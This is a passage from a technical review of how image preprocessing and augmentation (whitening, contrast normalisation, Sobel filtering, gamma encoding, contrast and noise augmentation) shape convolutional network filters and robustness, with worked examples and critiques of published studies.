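The paper states that the amplification changes $\lambda_i$ to $\alpha^2\lambda_i$, but it defines $\lambda_i^2$ as the average squared strength of the component, so $\lambda_i$ grows by a factor of $\alpha$ and only $\lambda_i^2$ grows by $\alpha^2$. This is probably a slip in notation, because the same sentence calls $\lambda_i$ an eigenvalue, which is the usual name for the squared quantity.

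Doubling the component with variance 0.01 raises its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2. After 100 steps, the learned filters' sensitivity to it is $(1-0.98^{100})/0.2$, or 4.3, slightly above the original 3.9. Mistakenly scaling the standard deviation by α² instead of α would raise it to 0.4 and give a sensitivity of 2.5, which is a decrease.

The filters' sensitivity of 4.3 is relative to the preprocessed images. Relative to the original images, it is twice that, or 8.7, because preprocessing has already doubled the component. Comparing filters across different kinds of preprocessing therefore requires treating the preprocessing as part of each filter.

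### Whitening and composite filters

Whitening rescales all the components at once. Let the columns of U be the principal components of the images, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of their standard deviations. The two standard versions are

$$x_{PCA}=\Lambda^{-1}U^{T}x,\qquad x_{ZCA}=U\Lambda^{-1}U^{T}x$$

PCA whitening measures the strength of each principal component in an image and divides it by that component's standard deviation. The result is a list of component strengths, with no spatial arrangement for a convolutional filter to slide across. ZCA whitening then converts the rescaled components back into pixels, so the result is still an image.

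Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, used ZCA whitening on 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from the web so that a model would learn more interesting regularities than the similarity of neighbouring pixels. After whitening, no single pixel value helps to predict any other. Each row of the whitening matrix is a filter the size of the image, but nearly all its weight falls around one pixel, because distant pixels are only weakly correlated. Whitening preserves edges and reduces regions of nearly uniform colour to zero. Multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers the original photograph.

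If M is the whitening matrix and w is a filter learned on whitened images, then

$$w^{T}(Mx)=(M^{T}w)^{T}x$$

so $M^{T}w$ is the composite filter on the original pixels. Take a patch of two pixels whose shared brightness has a standard deviation of 1 and whose difference component has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ZCA matrix is then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.5&-4.5\\-4.5&5.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The composite of the filter [1, 0] is [5.5, -4.5], which is close to an edge detector. A picture of the learned weights would be misleading about what the network responds to in a photograph, because the filter would look as if it responds to one pixel and ignores the other.

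Converting the filter back into an ordinary picture with the inverse of M gives [0.55, 0.45], the original patch that whitening turns into [1, 0]. This patch is almost uniform, although the composite filter mostly measures the difference between the two pixels. Both pictures are correct, but only the composite filter shows how the response depends on the original pixels.

Whitening also changes the sensitivities that training produces. In the formula, full whitening sets $m_i$ to $1/\lambda_i$, so gradient descent learns every component at the same speed. People often add a small constant ε to each variance before taking the square root, which limits how much whitening amplifies the weakest components. The table gives the sensitivity of the composite filters after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.5.

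| Preprocessing | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| Half contrast | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Middle component doubled | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.50 |
| Whitening with ε = 0.01 | 1.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Full whitening | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

Without preprocessing, the filters are most sensitive to intermediate detail. With full whitening, they are most sensitive to the finest detail, which in photographs is often noise. Whitening with ε = 0.01 gives the same values after 100 steps as the original images gave after 10,000, but slow learning no longer protects the filters from fine noise.

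### Does whitening help?

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared filters learned with and without ZCA whitening. They took random patches from CIFAR-10, rescaled each to zero mean and unit standard deviation, and trained four algorithms on them without labels. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct patches from a few active units, and sparse restricted Boltzmann machines learn a probability distribution over patches. K-means and Gaussian mixtures cluster the patches. A linear classifier then classified whole images from the learned features.

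The autoencoders and Boltzmann machines learned local, Gabor-like filters from whitened patches and, to a lesser extent, from unwhitened ones. The clustering algorithms depended much more on whitening and produced sharply localised filters only from whitened patches.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Whitening was crucial for clustering, but its effect was ambiguous for the other two algorithms. It clearly helped Boltzmann machines with 100 features, but the advantage disappeared with more features. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that whitening uniformly improves performance, whatever the algorithm.

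K-means needs whitening because it assigns each patch to the nearest cluster centre by Euclidean distance. In the two-pixel example, a typical variation in shared brightness moves a patch by 1, and a typical variation in the difference between the pixels moves it by 0.1, so the clusters mostly sort patches by brightness. After whitening, both variations affect the distance equally. With whitening and 1,600 features, the better of two k-means variants reached 77.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 73.4% for the autoencoder and 72.4% for the Boltzmann machine.

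For networks trained with labels, the evidence is less favourable. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, argue that whitening can reduce accuracy on new images or even bring it down to chance. Their proof covers networks in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel and the random starting weights favour no direction. Let X hold one training image per column, let Z = WX be the first-layer outputs, and let L be the error. A training step then changes the outputs to

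$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_t}\,K,\qquad K=X^{T}X$$

Each entry of K is the dot product of two images, so K measures how similar every pair of images is. The network learns about the images only through these similarities. If there are no more images than pixel values per image, full whitening turns K into the identity matrix. Two photographs of cats are then no more alike than a cat and a truck, and the network has no basis for applying what it learned from one image to another.

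The result is less extreme if the whitening matrix is computed from the training images alone, because new images can still resemble some training images more than others. The effect also weakens as the number of images grows, and Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to do little harm when there are far more images than pixel values in each image.

In one set of experiments, fully connected networks performed at chance on CIFAR-10 when the training and test images were whitened together and the dataset had fewer images than each image had pixel values. Performance recovered only gradually as the dataset grew. At the largest size, with about ten times as many training images as pixel values per image, a 20% performance gap remained between whitened and unwhitened data.

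The information lost to whitening can't easily explain so large a gap. Wadia and colleagues prove that, for n images with d pixel values each, about $nd-d^2/2$ numbers determine the predictions without whitening, and at most $nd-d^2$ with it. When n = 10d, these are 9.5d² and 9d², a reduction of about 5%.

Their analysis of linear networks explains this better. Whitening doesn't change the final solution when there are more images than pixel values per image, but it changes the order in which the network learns the components of the images. Normally the network learns strong components first, and engineers stop training when accuracy on held-out images is best. If the strong components carry most of the useful signal and the weak ones mostly carry noise, stopping then leaves out much of the noise. On whitened images, the network learns the strong and weak components at the same time.

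Wadia and colleagues also tested a wide residual network, which their proof doesn't cover because it is convolutional. It also did worse on whitened images, even when there were more training images than pixel values in each image. But it started to recover at smaller dataset sizes than fully connected networks did, perhaps because convolution builds in some knowledge about images that they have to learn.

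Differences in the data and learning methods help reconcile the two papers. Coates and colleagues whitened small patches of 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, which have only 108 values each, and a photograph collection supplies a huge number of them. Wadia and colleagues whitened whole images with 3,072 values each. Coates and colleagues also learned their filters by clustering, which doesn't progress gradually from strong to weak components, so whitening has no such progression to disrupt.

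Partial whitening may be a good compromise. Wadia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with a second-order optimiser, which rescales updates much as whitening rescales images. Without regularisation, the optimiser reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent, but did worse on test images. With an intermediate amount of regularisation, it was faster than gradient descent and performed slightly better. This supports leaving weak components weak, though it is indirect evidence about whitening images. Wadia and colleagues note that batch normalisation has largely replaced whitening in practice.

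### Dividing by the image's own contrast

Global contrast normalisation subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A two-pixel image with values 100 and 140 becomes [-1, +1], and so does one with values 110 and 130. The filter [-1, +1] therefore gives 2 for both images. Normalising with dataset-wide constants would have left the second response half as large as the first.

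A linear filter cannot reproduce local contrast normalisation, because doubling an image's contrast doubles the contrast-dependent part of the filter's response but leaves the normalised image unchanged. Normalisation also removes the original contrast, so the network can't use haze or faint lighting as a cue in the way it could before.

Local contrast normalisation does the same within a neighbourhood. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, used a version that the lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce along with the results. For a greyscale image it computes

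$$v_{jk}=x_{jk}-\sum_{p,q}g_{pq}\,x_{j+p,k+q},\qquad y_{jk}=\frac{v_{jk}}{\max(c,\sigma_{jk})},\qquad \sigma_{jk}^2=\sum_{p,q}g_{pq}\,v_{j+p,k+q}^2$$

The weights g form a Gaussian window of 9 by 9 pixels and sum to 1. The first step subtracts the local average. The second divides by the local standard deviation σ or by c, the average of σ over the image, whichever is larger.

The floor prevents faint noise in a clear sky from becoming as strong as the texture of a tree. Suppose σ is 4 in half of an image and 36 in the other half, so the floor c is 20. The textured half ends up with a standard deviation of 1 and the smooth half with 0.2, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to 5. Without the floor, both halves would have a standard deviation of 1. Because c is an average of σ, it halves when the contrast of the whole image halves, and the output stays the same, which would not be true with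 a fixed floor.

Local normalisation also changes statistics that fixed rescaling does not change. For example, if an image has zero-mean Gaussian pixel values with a standard deviation of 1 in one half and 3 in the other, their average square is 5 and their average fourth power is 123, so the excess kurtosis is 123/25 - 3, or 1.92. Dividing each half by its own standard deviation brings the excess kurtosis to zero. According to Lufkin and colleagues' theory, lower excess kurtosis makes local filters more likely. Real photographs are more complicated than this example, so the prediction needs testing.

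Jarrett and colleagues measured how normalisation affects accuracy, but mainly when it is applied to the filters' outputs inside the network. They trained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about a hundred categories, using 30 images from each. Their networks had two stages, each with a bank of filters, a step that takes absolute values, and average pooling. They compared accuracy with and without local contrast normalisation between the absolute-value step and the pooling.

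| How the filters were obtained | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, not trained | 33.7% | 62.9% |
| Learned without labels | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Random start, then trained with labels | 59.5% | 64.7% |
| Learned without labels, then trained with labels | 60.5% | 65.5% |

Normalisation added 29 percentage points with random filters but only about 5 with filters trained on labels, so training can compensate for most of what normalisation provides. With normalisation in place, learning the filters made little difference on this small dataset. Hand-designed Gabor filters did no better than random ones in a single-stage network, reaching 52.3% against 53.3%.

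Part of the reason is that a random filter, although it looks like noise, becomes somewhat selective for orientation once the later steps are included. Jarrett and colleagues searched for the input that most strongly activated each unit after normalisation and pooling, and found faint, noisy gratings with a definite orientation. The best inputs for learned filters were similar.

The advantage shrinks with more training data. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, a network trained on all 4,860 images per category had an error of 5.6% with both absolute values and normalisation and 6.9% with neither, a comparison that doesn't separate the effects of the two steps. Random filters did about as well as trained ones when there were few training images, but fell clearly behind as the number grew, so the Caltech-101 result doesn't mean that learned filters are generally unnecessary.

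Jarrett and colleagues also found that normalisation seemed to make supervised training considerably faster. They suggest that it gives the variables similar variances, as whitening does. The resemblance is limited because whitening equalises components across the dataset, while local normalisation equalises places within an image.

*What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up paper written in 2011, reports that normalisation preserves more information about the input in the network's later responses. This is surprising because normalisation discards the local mean and contrast. One possible explanation is that it strengthens faint patterns that later steps would otherwise lose.

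The same paper applied local normalisation to the photographs themselves before training. A network trained on them with labels and a penalty that kept its responses sparse learned noisy edge detectors in its first layer. Local normalisation isn't necessary to learn edge detectors, since networks also learn them from images that have only been shifted and scaled by constants.

### Sobel filtering

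The horizontal version of the Sobel filter, which measures local differences in brightness, is

$$S_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the vertical version is the same grid turned on its side. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* used a fixed transformation based on these filters to remove colour and increase local contrast. With it, the first layer learned edge detectors instead of mostly colour filters.

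Sobel filtering is linear, so each first-layer filter combines with it into a single composite filter on the original brightness values. Even a first-layer filter that picks out one point of the horizontal Sobel output has $S_x$ as its composite, which is already an edge detector. All composite filters have weights that sum to zero, and none of them can respond to colour. Training still determines which edges and scales the filters detect, but the preprocessing causes the absence of colour filters.

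Unlike ZCA whitening, Sobel filtering is irreversible, because it discards colour and overall brightness. It resembles whitening in bringing the amplitudes of coarse and moderately fine detail closer together. The horizontal filter multiplies the amplitude of a vertical grating of f cycles per pixel by 8 sin(2πf). Under a 1/f² power spectrum, gratings that repeat every 20 and every 4 pixels could have amplitudes of 5 and 1. Sobel filtering changes these to about 12.4 and 8, so the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5. In the linear theory, the network would then learn the finer grating sooner relative to the coarse one. Sobel filtering differs from whitening on the very finest detail, because it removes a grating that alternates from pixel to pixel.

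*Deep Clustering* uses a Sobel filter because researchers had already found it difficult to train networks without labels on raw colour images. The method repeatedly groups images by k-means and trains the network to predict the groups. If the early groups reflect colour, training favours colour detectors, which can reinforce the same grouping in the next round. Sobel filtering prevents this by removing colour. The method also whitens the network's output features before clustering, which fits Coates and colleagues' finding that k-means works poorly with correlated inputs.

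### Gamma and tone mapping

Photographs have usually gone through some contrast processing before an engineer receives them. A camera sensor measures an amount of light roughly in proportion to its intensity, but ordinary image files store a compressed version. Ignoring a small adjustment near black, the stored value is approximately

$$V=255\,L^{1/2.2}$$

where L is the light intensity on a scale from 0 to 1. This is gamma encoding. Intensities of 0.1 and 0.2 become about 90 and 123, a difference of 33. Intensities of 0.8 and 0.9 become 230 and 243, a difference of only 13. The filter [-1, +1] therefore responds more than twice as strongly to the darker pair, although the difference in light is the same.

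Gamma encoding also makes the response to a surface less dependent on its lighting. If a shadow reduces the light on a striped shirt to a tenth, the difference between the stripes also falls to a tenth in the sensor's measurements. In the stored image it falls only to $0.1^{1/2.2}$, or about 35%. Local contrast normalisation would remove the shadow's effect on the response altogether, apart from the effect of the floor on its divisor.

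Because the curve is nonlinear, a first-layer filter can't compensate for it by changing its weights, though later layers could approximate its inverse. In principle, the curve discards no information, since it gives every intensity its own stored value. Rounding to 256 levels and clipping very bright areas to white do discard some.

Tone mapping applies a further curve, which many cameras set separately for each photograph or even each region. The same light can then produce different pixel values in two pictures, so its intensity cannot be recovered from the pixel value alone. Regional tone mapping is much like local contrast normalisation because it can brighten the texture in a shadow while limiting the contrast of a bright sky.

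The power spectra and pixel distributions that shape the filters therefore depend partly on the camera. Under the linear theory, a network trained directly on sensor measurements should learn a different energy profile if gamma and tone mapping change the relative variances of the components. A fair test would need to match the overall contrast of the two image sets or adjust the learning rate, because a difference in scale alone could change the profile.

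## What changes when training images vary in contrast?

Most classifiers don't normalise each photograph by its own contrast, so a faded photograph is still faded when it reaches the network. How well they classify low-contrast photographs depends mostly on whether their training data included such photographs.

### Why lowering contrast can change the label

Take an image with its mean already subtracted. Lowering the contrast multiplies every pixel value by some c between 0 and 1, and the response of a filter without a bias shrinks by the same factor. Replacing negative responses with zero, an operation called ReLU, preserves the factor, and so do pooling and adding responses together. The factor therefore passes through every layer to the class scores:

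$$f(cx)=c\,f(x)\qquad\text{for } c>0$$

Lowering the contrast reduces the network's confidence but doesn't change which class scores highest. Softmax, the usual last step, turns a lead of 4 over a single other class into a probability of 98%. Halving the contrast reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%.

Biases break this rule because they don't shrink with the image's contrast, so they count for more in a faded image. Suppose a unit responds to an edge with 40 at full contrast and 20 at half contrast. The score for "goldfish" equals that response, and the score for "tench" is half the response plus a bias of 12. Goldfish scores higher at full contrast, 40 to 32, but tench scores higher at half contrast, 22 to 20.

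Batch normalisation has the same effect after training, because it then uses stored statistics. If the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 40, a response of 40 becomes 0.75. Halving the contrast reduces the response to 20, which becomes 0.25, a third of the earlier value instead of half.

The experiments below lower contrast in a slightly different way. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they compute

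$$I_c=c\,I+\frac{1-c}{2}$$

which pulls each pixel towards mid-grey, 0.5, and not towards the image's own mean. A dark photograph with an average of 0.2 ends up with an average of 0.485 at 5% contrast, so the operation changes brightness too. Mid-grey isn't zero after normalisation, either. With PyTorch's constants it becomes 0.07 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.42 in blue. At 5% contrast the photograph's own variation has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and it sits on a constant blue offset of 0.40. Even a network without biases could change its answer under these conditions.

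### Pretrained networks on faded photographs

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 photographs at eleven contrast levels from 1% to 100%. Inception-V3 and three versions of VGG largely kept their accuracy down to about 40% contrast, while AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets lost it much sooner. The only pattern that separated the groups was that the tolerant networks had at least two convolutional layers, and the others one, before the first max-pooling step, which keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

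To find the source of the tolerance, the researchers recorded which filter responded most strongly at each position in the first five convolutional layers. They then measured how often that filter remained the strongest when the contrast changed, using only cases in which the network gave the same label. In Inception-V3, the shares for the five layers were 94%, 82%, 61%, 84% and 98%. The lowest, 61%, was in the last layer before the first pooling step. All four tolerant networks had their lowest share at that point and their highest in the fifth layer, while AlexNet's shares stayed between 59% and 68%.

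The paper's measurement doesn't establish its conclusion that the layer before pooling absorbs the variation in contrast and keeps it from later layers. If a network only scaled its responses, the strongest filter would be the same at every contrast, and the share would be 100% in every layer. A low share therefore shows that biases or offsets have changed the ranking of the filters. The measure ignores the size of the responses, so it can't show that they vary less when they leave the layer.

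A year later, the same researchers cast doubt on the architectural explanation in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2019), because the earlier networks had been trained differently. They trained InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet201 from scratch under identical conditions and found that, as contrast fell, all three lost accuracy at similar rates. Extra layers before the first pooling step helped only slightly. The optimiser mattered more. Adam gave higher accuracy than plain gradient descent at low contrast, although the two also used different learning rates.

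### Contrast augmentation

The 2019 study also tested thirteen pretrained ImageNet networks at seven contrast levels. All of them kept their accuracy at 75% contrast, were much less accurate at 5%, and did no better than chance at 1%. The researchers then trained five of them for five more passes through ImageNet, setting the contrast of each training image at random between 1% and 100%. The table gives the percentage of correct labels before and after this extra training.

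| Network | 100% contrast | 15% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77 → 77 | 74 → 77 | 49 → 75 | 0 → 60 |
| ResNet50 | 74 → 74 | 40 → 74 | 7 → 71 | 0 → 52 |
| VGG16 | 70 → 71 | 53 → 70 | 15 → 65 | 1 → 50 |
| NASNetMobile | 73 → 73 | 66 → 71 | 27 → 70 | 0 → 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 → 71 | 38 → 69 | 5 → 66 | 0 → 40 |

Most of the improvement came in the first pass, and accuracy at full contrast didn't drop. Networks trained from scratch with varied contrast also kept their full accuracy down to 5% contrast, so the extra training time doesn't explain the improvement.

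The same formula produced the training and test images, so these figures measure tolerance to that formula, and fog or dim light may be harder. Some of the benefit carried over to other image changes. The retrained networks did up to about 20% better on images with a gamma curve that brightens dark areas, but up to about 2% worse with the opposite curve. Their accuracy on blurred and noisy images hardly changed.

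The linear theory suggests that varied contrast should change the filters only modestly, because lower contrast acts like a lower learning rate and doesn't require a new kind of edge detector. When contrast c varies evenly between 1% and 100%, c² averages about a third, so the first layer learns roughly as if it had trained for a third as many steps.

### Nearly identical weights, different behaviour

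Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner compared the weights of each network before and after the additional training and found correlations above 99.9%. Yet one ResNet50's accuracy on photographs at 5% contrast rose from 7% to 71%. The first few layers changed most, as one might expect for a property as basic as contrast. ResNet50 also had a group of 1-by-1 filters, which combine other filters' responses at a single position, and many of these had correlations below 75%. But the activity of these filters changed in much the same way whether or not the original network classified a low-contrast photograph correctly, and no single filter or layer explained the improvement.

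The weights perhaps changed more than the correlation suggests. The paper puts the change at about 1% of a typical weight, but its table gives average differences of 0.0004 to 0.0025, which is 4% to 25% of the typical weight range of about 0.01 mentioned in the text. A correlation of 0.999 is also compatible with a noticeable change. If the weights have the same spread before and after training, the typical difference is √(2 × 0.001), or about 4.5% of that spread.

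Correlation also doesn't detect a constant added to every weight in a filter, which matters a great deal when contrast varies. The filters [-1, 0, +1] and [-0.9, +0.1, +1.1] differ by 0.1 in each weight, yet their correlation is exactly 1. Both give 2 on the pixels -1, 0 and 1, and 0.1 when the contrast falls to 5%. If the faded pixels also have a constant offset of 0.4, the first filter still gives 0.1, but the second gives 0.22, of which 0.12 comes from the offset.

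Changes in the biases and stored batch-normalisation statistics may also contribute to the improvement. The paper's main text doesn't discuss the stored statistics, which training normally updates along with the weights. These statistics can't explain all of the improvement, because VGG16 has no batch normalisation and still improved from 15% to 65%. Copying only the biases and stored statistics from a retrained network into the original would show how much they contribute.

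### Filters with balanced weights

Perez and Yu (2025), in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, modify the filters themselves to counter offsets. They describe a lighting change as gx + o, where every pixel value x has the same gain g and offset o. Their method divides a filter's positive weights by their sum and its negative weights by the absolute value of theirs, then applies a learned scale and shift. A filter with weights of both signs then sums to zero, so it cancels any uniform offset, as [-1, +1] does. A filter with only positive weights becomes a weighted average. They trained a ResNet-34 this way on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on altered ones, alongside larger models.

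| Model | Original | Mild change of gain and offset | Change centred on one spot | Large brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 68.6% | 36.8% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-34, normalised filters | 73.2% | 72.8% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L | 79.3% | 72.8% | 41.8% | 1.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 68.1% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 49.1% |

ViT-L is a large vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image instead of using convolution. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned images but not specifically on ImageNet's categories, which partly explains its lower starting point.

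These improvements have more to do with brightness than with contrast. The mild test multiplied pixel values by only 0.7 to 1.3, and the largest difference appeared when an offset as large as the full pixel range was added to every pixel. A balanced filter's response still halves when contrast halves, and the learned shift after it is still a bias, which does not scale with contrast.

Augmentation does nearly as well as normalised filters when the changes are mild. On CIFAR-10, training an ordinary ResNet-20 with gain and offset changes of up to 10% raised its accuracy on the mild test from 87.9% to 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for normalised filters with the same augmentation. On the large brightness shift, the augmented ordinary network reached 76.9%, against 90.8% for normalised filters. Both kinds of ResNet-34 did poorly on real low-light photographs, though normalised filters raised accuracy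 from 28.3% to 34.2%.

### How faint a pattern can newer models detect?

The table suggests that large pretrained models can still lose accuracy when lighting changes, and that training on a broader range of images helps. It doesn't include contrast as low as the 5% in the older studies. More recent work on low contrast mostly measures the faintest pattern a model can detect.

The contrast sensitivity function gives 1 divided by the lowest detectable contrast at each spatial frequency. People are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. A network has no obvious equivalent of reporting that it sees something, so researchers have to choose how to measure detection, and the results depend on that choice.

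Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, attached a linear classifier to each of 240 pretrained networks and trained it to pick which of two natural photographs had higher contrast. They then tested whether it could identify which of two images contained a grating. The resulting sensitivity curves resembled those of humans, peaking at intermediate frequencies for brightness and declining towards high frequencies for colour. Networks trained to remove noise or reconstruct images came closest to human vision, but object classifiers also showed the pattern.

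Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, object that results are biased when they come from a classifier trained to compare contrast. Without extra training, they measured the angle between a model's features for a faint pattern and for a uniform field. None of the 45 models followed the human curve of sensitivity across spatial frequencies. DINOv2, a model trained without labels, was most sensitive at intermediate frequencies, while OpenCLIP's sensitivity varied very unevenly with frequency. Most models were less sensitive to faint patterns than people are. The angle is also only one possible readout, and the researchers chose it because it agreed best with human data.

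Chatbots that accept images can simply answer a question. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed such models filtered noise at 160 contrast levels and asked whether it contained a pattern. They fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

and took the contrast at which it reaches 50% as the threshold. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12. Across eight open models, the correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both its shape and its height. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5VL scored 0.86 and the 7-billion-parameter version only 0.31. Answers also changed with the wording of the question, so a measured threshold partly reflects how a model uses words such as "pattern" and "visible".

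These models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026. The architecture does not make low sensitivity inevitable. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019), a ResNet-18 trained specifically to detect gratings in noise came within 3%, on average, of the best contrast sensitivity any detector could achieve.

### Imitating an infant's contrast sensitivity

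Human contrast sensitivity improves over years of childhood. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this by degrading training images heavily at first and less as training went on. Their schedule, which compresses 25 years of development into one training run, combines blur, faded colour and reduced contrast sensitivity. For the last of these, the software splits an image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component weaker than

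$$T_t=\frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the simulated age in months, $P_{max}$ is the power of the image's strongest component, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and $C_t$ = 0, the threshold is one ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power. If $C_t$ is 0.5 at 200 months and λ is 100, the threshold is a quarter of that.

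The threshold removes weak components of an image entirely and keeps strong ones at full strength, so it can take away a cue that the network would otherwise have used. Fading the image, by contrast, weakens all components by the same factor.

Lu and colleagues tested whether their networks relied on shape or texture by showing them pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the outline, among answers that match either object. It was 0.34 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, 0.41 with the blur schedule alone, 0.73 with the contrast schedule alone, and 0.85 with all three schedules. The contrast schedule also contributed most to accuracy on corrupted images.

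The comparison with blur doesn't fully separate the effects of contrast and blur. Weak components in photographs are mostly high-frequency, so the threshold also removes fine detail, by an amount that depends on the image. Lu and colleagues argue that strong low-frequency components carry an object's overall structure and weak ones carry little shape information, which would explain why blur alone does less. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, though the full schedule raised shape bias in all nine architectures tested.

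Shuffling the levels of degradation over the course of training produced a lower shape bias than the infant-to-adult sequence, so the effect depends partly on order and not only on the variety of images. The balanced version of the schedule lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on a set of 1.5 million photographs. A milder version raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0% and still doubled shape bias, to 0.70.

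*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai and Lin, 2026) also reports better object recognition from an infant-like schedule. That schedule varies colour, sharpness and continuity over time but leaves out contrast sensitivity, so the paper can't confirm that contrast is the most important factor.

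## What do noise, blur and erased patches do to the filters?

Unlike fading, noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, and networks trained on noisy or blurred images generally respond less to it. Erasing a patch removes coarse and fine detail together, so it does not favor coarse filters.

### Why noise favours coarse filters

Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number to every pixel, with new numbers each time the network processes the image. This noise is white, meaning it has the same average power at every spatial frequency. A photograph's power falls to about a quarter with each doubling of frequency, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the image's power divided by the noise's power) falls at the same rate and is worst at high frequencies.

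Suppose a coarse band has a variance of 1 and a fine band has 0.01, and noise adds 0.1 to each. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 in the coarse band and 0.1 in the fine one, so a filter that measures the fine band mostly measures noise.

The linear theory shows how training responds. For a filter w, an image x with label y, and noise n of variance σ² in each pixel, the squared error averaged over the noise is

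$$\big\langle (y-w^{T}x-w^{T}n)^2\big\rangle=(y-w^{T}x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Noise therefore acts as a penalty on squared weights, and the penalty is the same at every frequency. To get a typical response of 1 from the coarse band, a filter needs a weight of 1, which adds 0.1 to the error. To get the same response from the fine band it needs a weight of 10, which adds 10. With this penalty, the formula for the sensitivity to component i becomes

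$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\Big[1-\big(1-\eta(\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2)\big)^t\Big]$$

In the earlier example without noise, the sensitivity after 100 steps was 1 for the coarse band and 3.9 for the fine band, and more training raised the fine band's to 10. With the noise, the sensitivity is 0.91 for both bands, and more training doesn't raise it. The peak of the energy profile therefore stops moving towards finer detail when it reaches the component whose variance equals the noise variance.

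Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive a similar penalty for nonlinear networks. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its input replaces the weights, and there are further terms, which are usually small. They describe the penalty as acting on "high-frequency" functions, meaning functions whose outputs change quickly as the input changes, which isn't the same as fine detail in an image.

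### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measure a trained network's sensitivity to each spatial frequency in four steps:

1. Make a grating U with one frequency and one orientation, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add it to a test image X with strength v and a random sign r, giving $\tilde X = X + rvU$. In a colour image, do this separately for each channel.
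3. Run the network on both images. Record how far apart the outputs of a chosen layer are, $\lVert z(X)-z(\tilde X)\rVert$, and whether the network mislabels the altered image.
4. Average over many images, plot the result as one point, and repeat for every frequency and orientation. The lowest frequencies go in the middle of the map and the highest at its edges.

On CIFAR-10 they used a strength of 4. Spread over 32 by 32 pixels, this typically changes each pixel value by 4/32, or 0.125, about 32 of the 255 grey levels.

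Convolution is linear, so subtracting one first-layer output from the other cancels the image and leaves only the filters' response to the grating. The first-layer map is therefore close to an energy profile measured with gratings instead of principal components. For a layer containing only the filter [-1, +1], the map would be dark in the middle and brightest for vertical stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel. The map of test errors depends on the whole network, so it can disagree with the first-layer map.

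Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors when they added gratings to the images, except at the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

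The same trade-off appears with more realistic corruptions. Noise training raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% on images with shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in low light. It lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 71.9% on foggy images and from 82.3% to 57.0% on low-contrast ones. Yin and colleagues argue that these losses occur because fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies, on which a noise-trained network depends more. Accuracy may also fall at low contrast simply because a network that has learned to ignore patterns weaker than the noise also ignores the faint patterns in a faded photograph.

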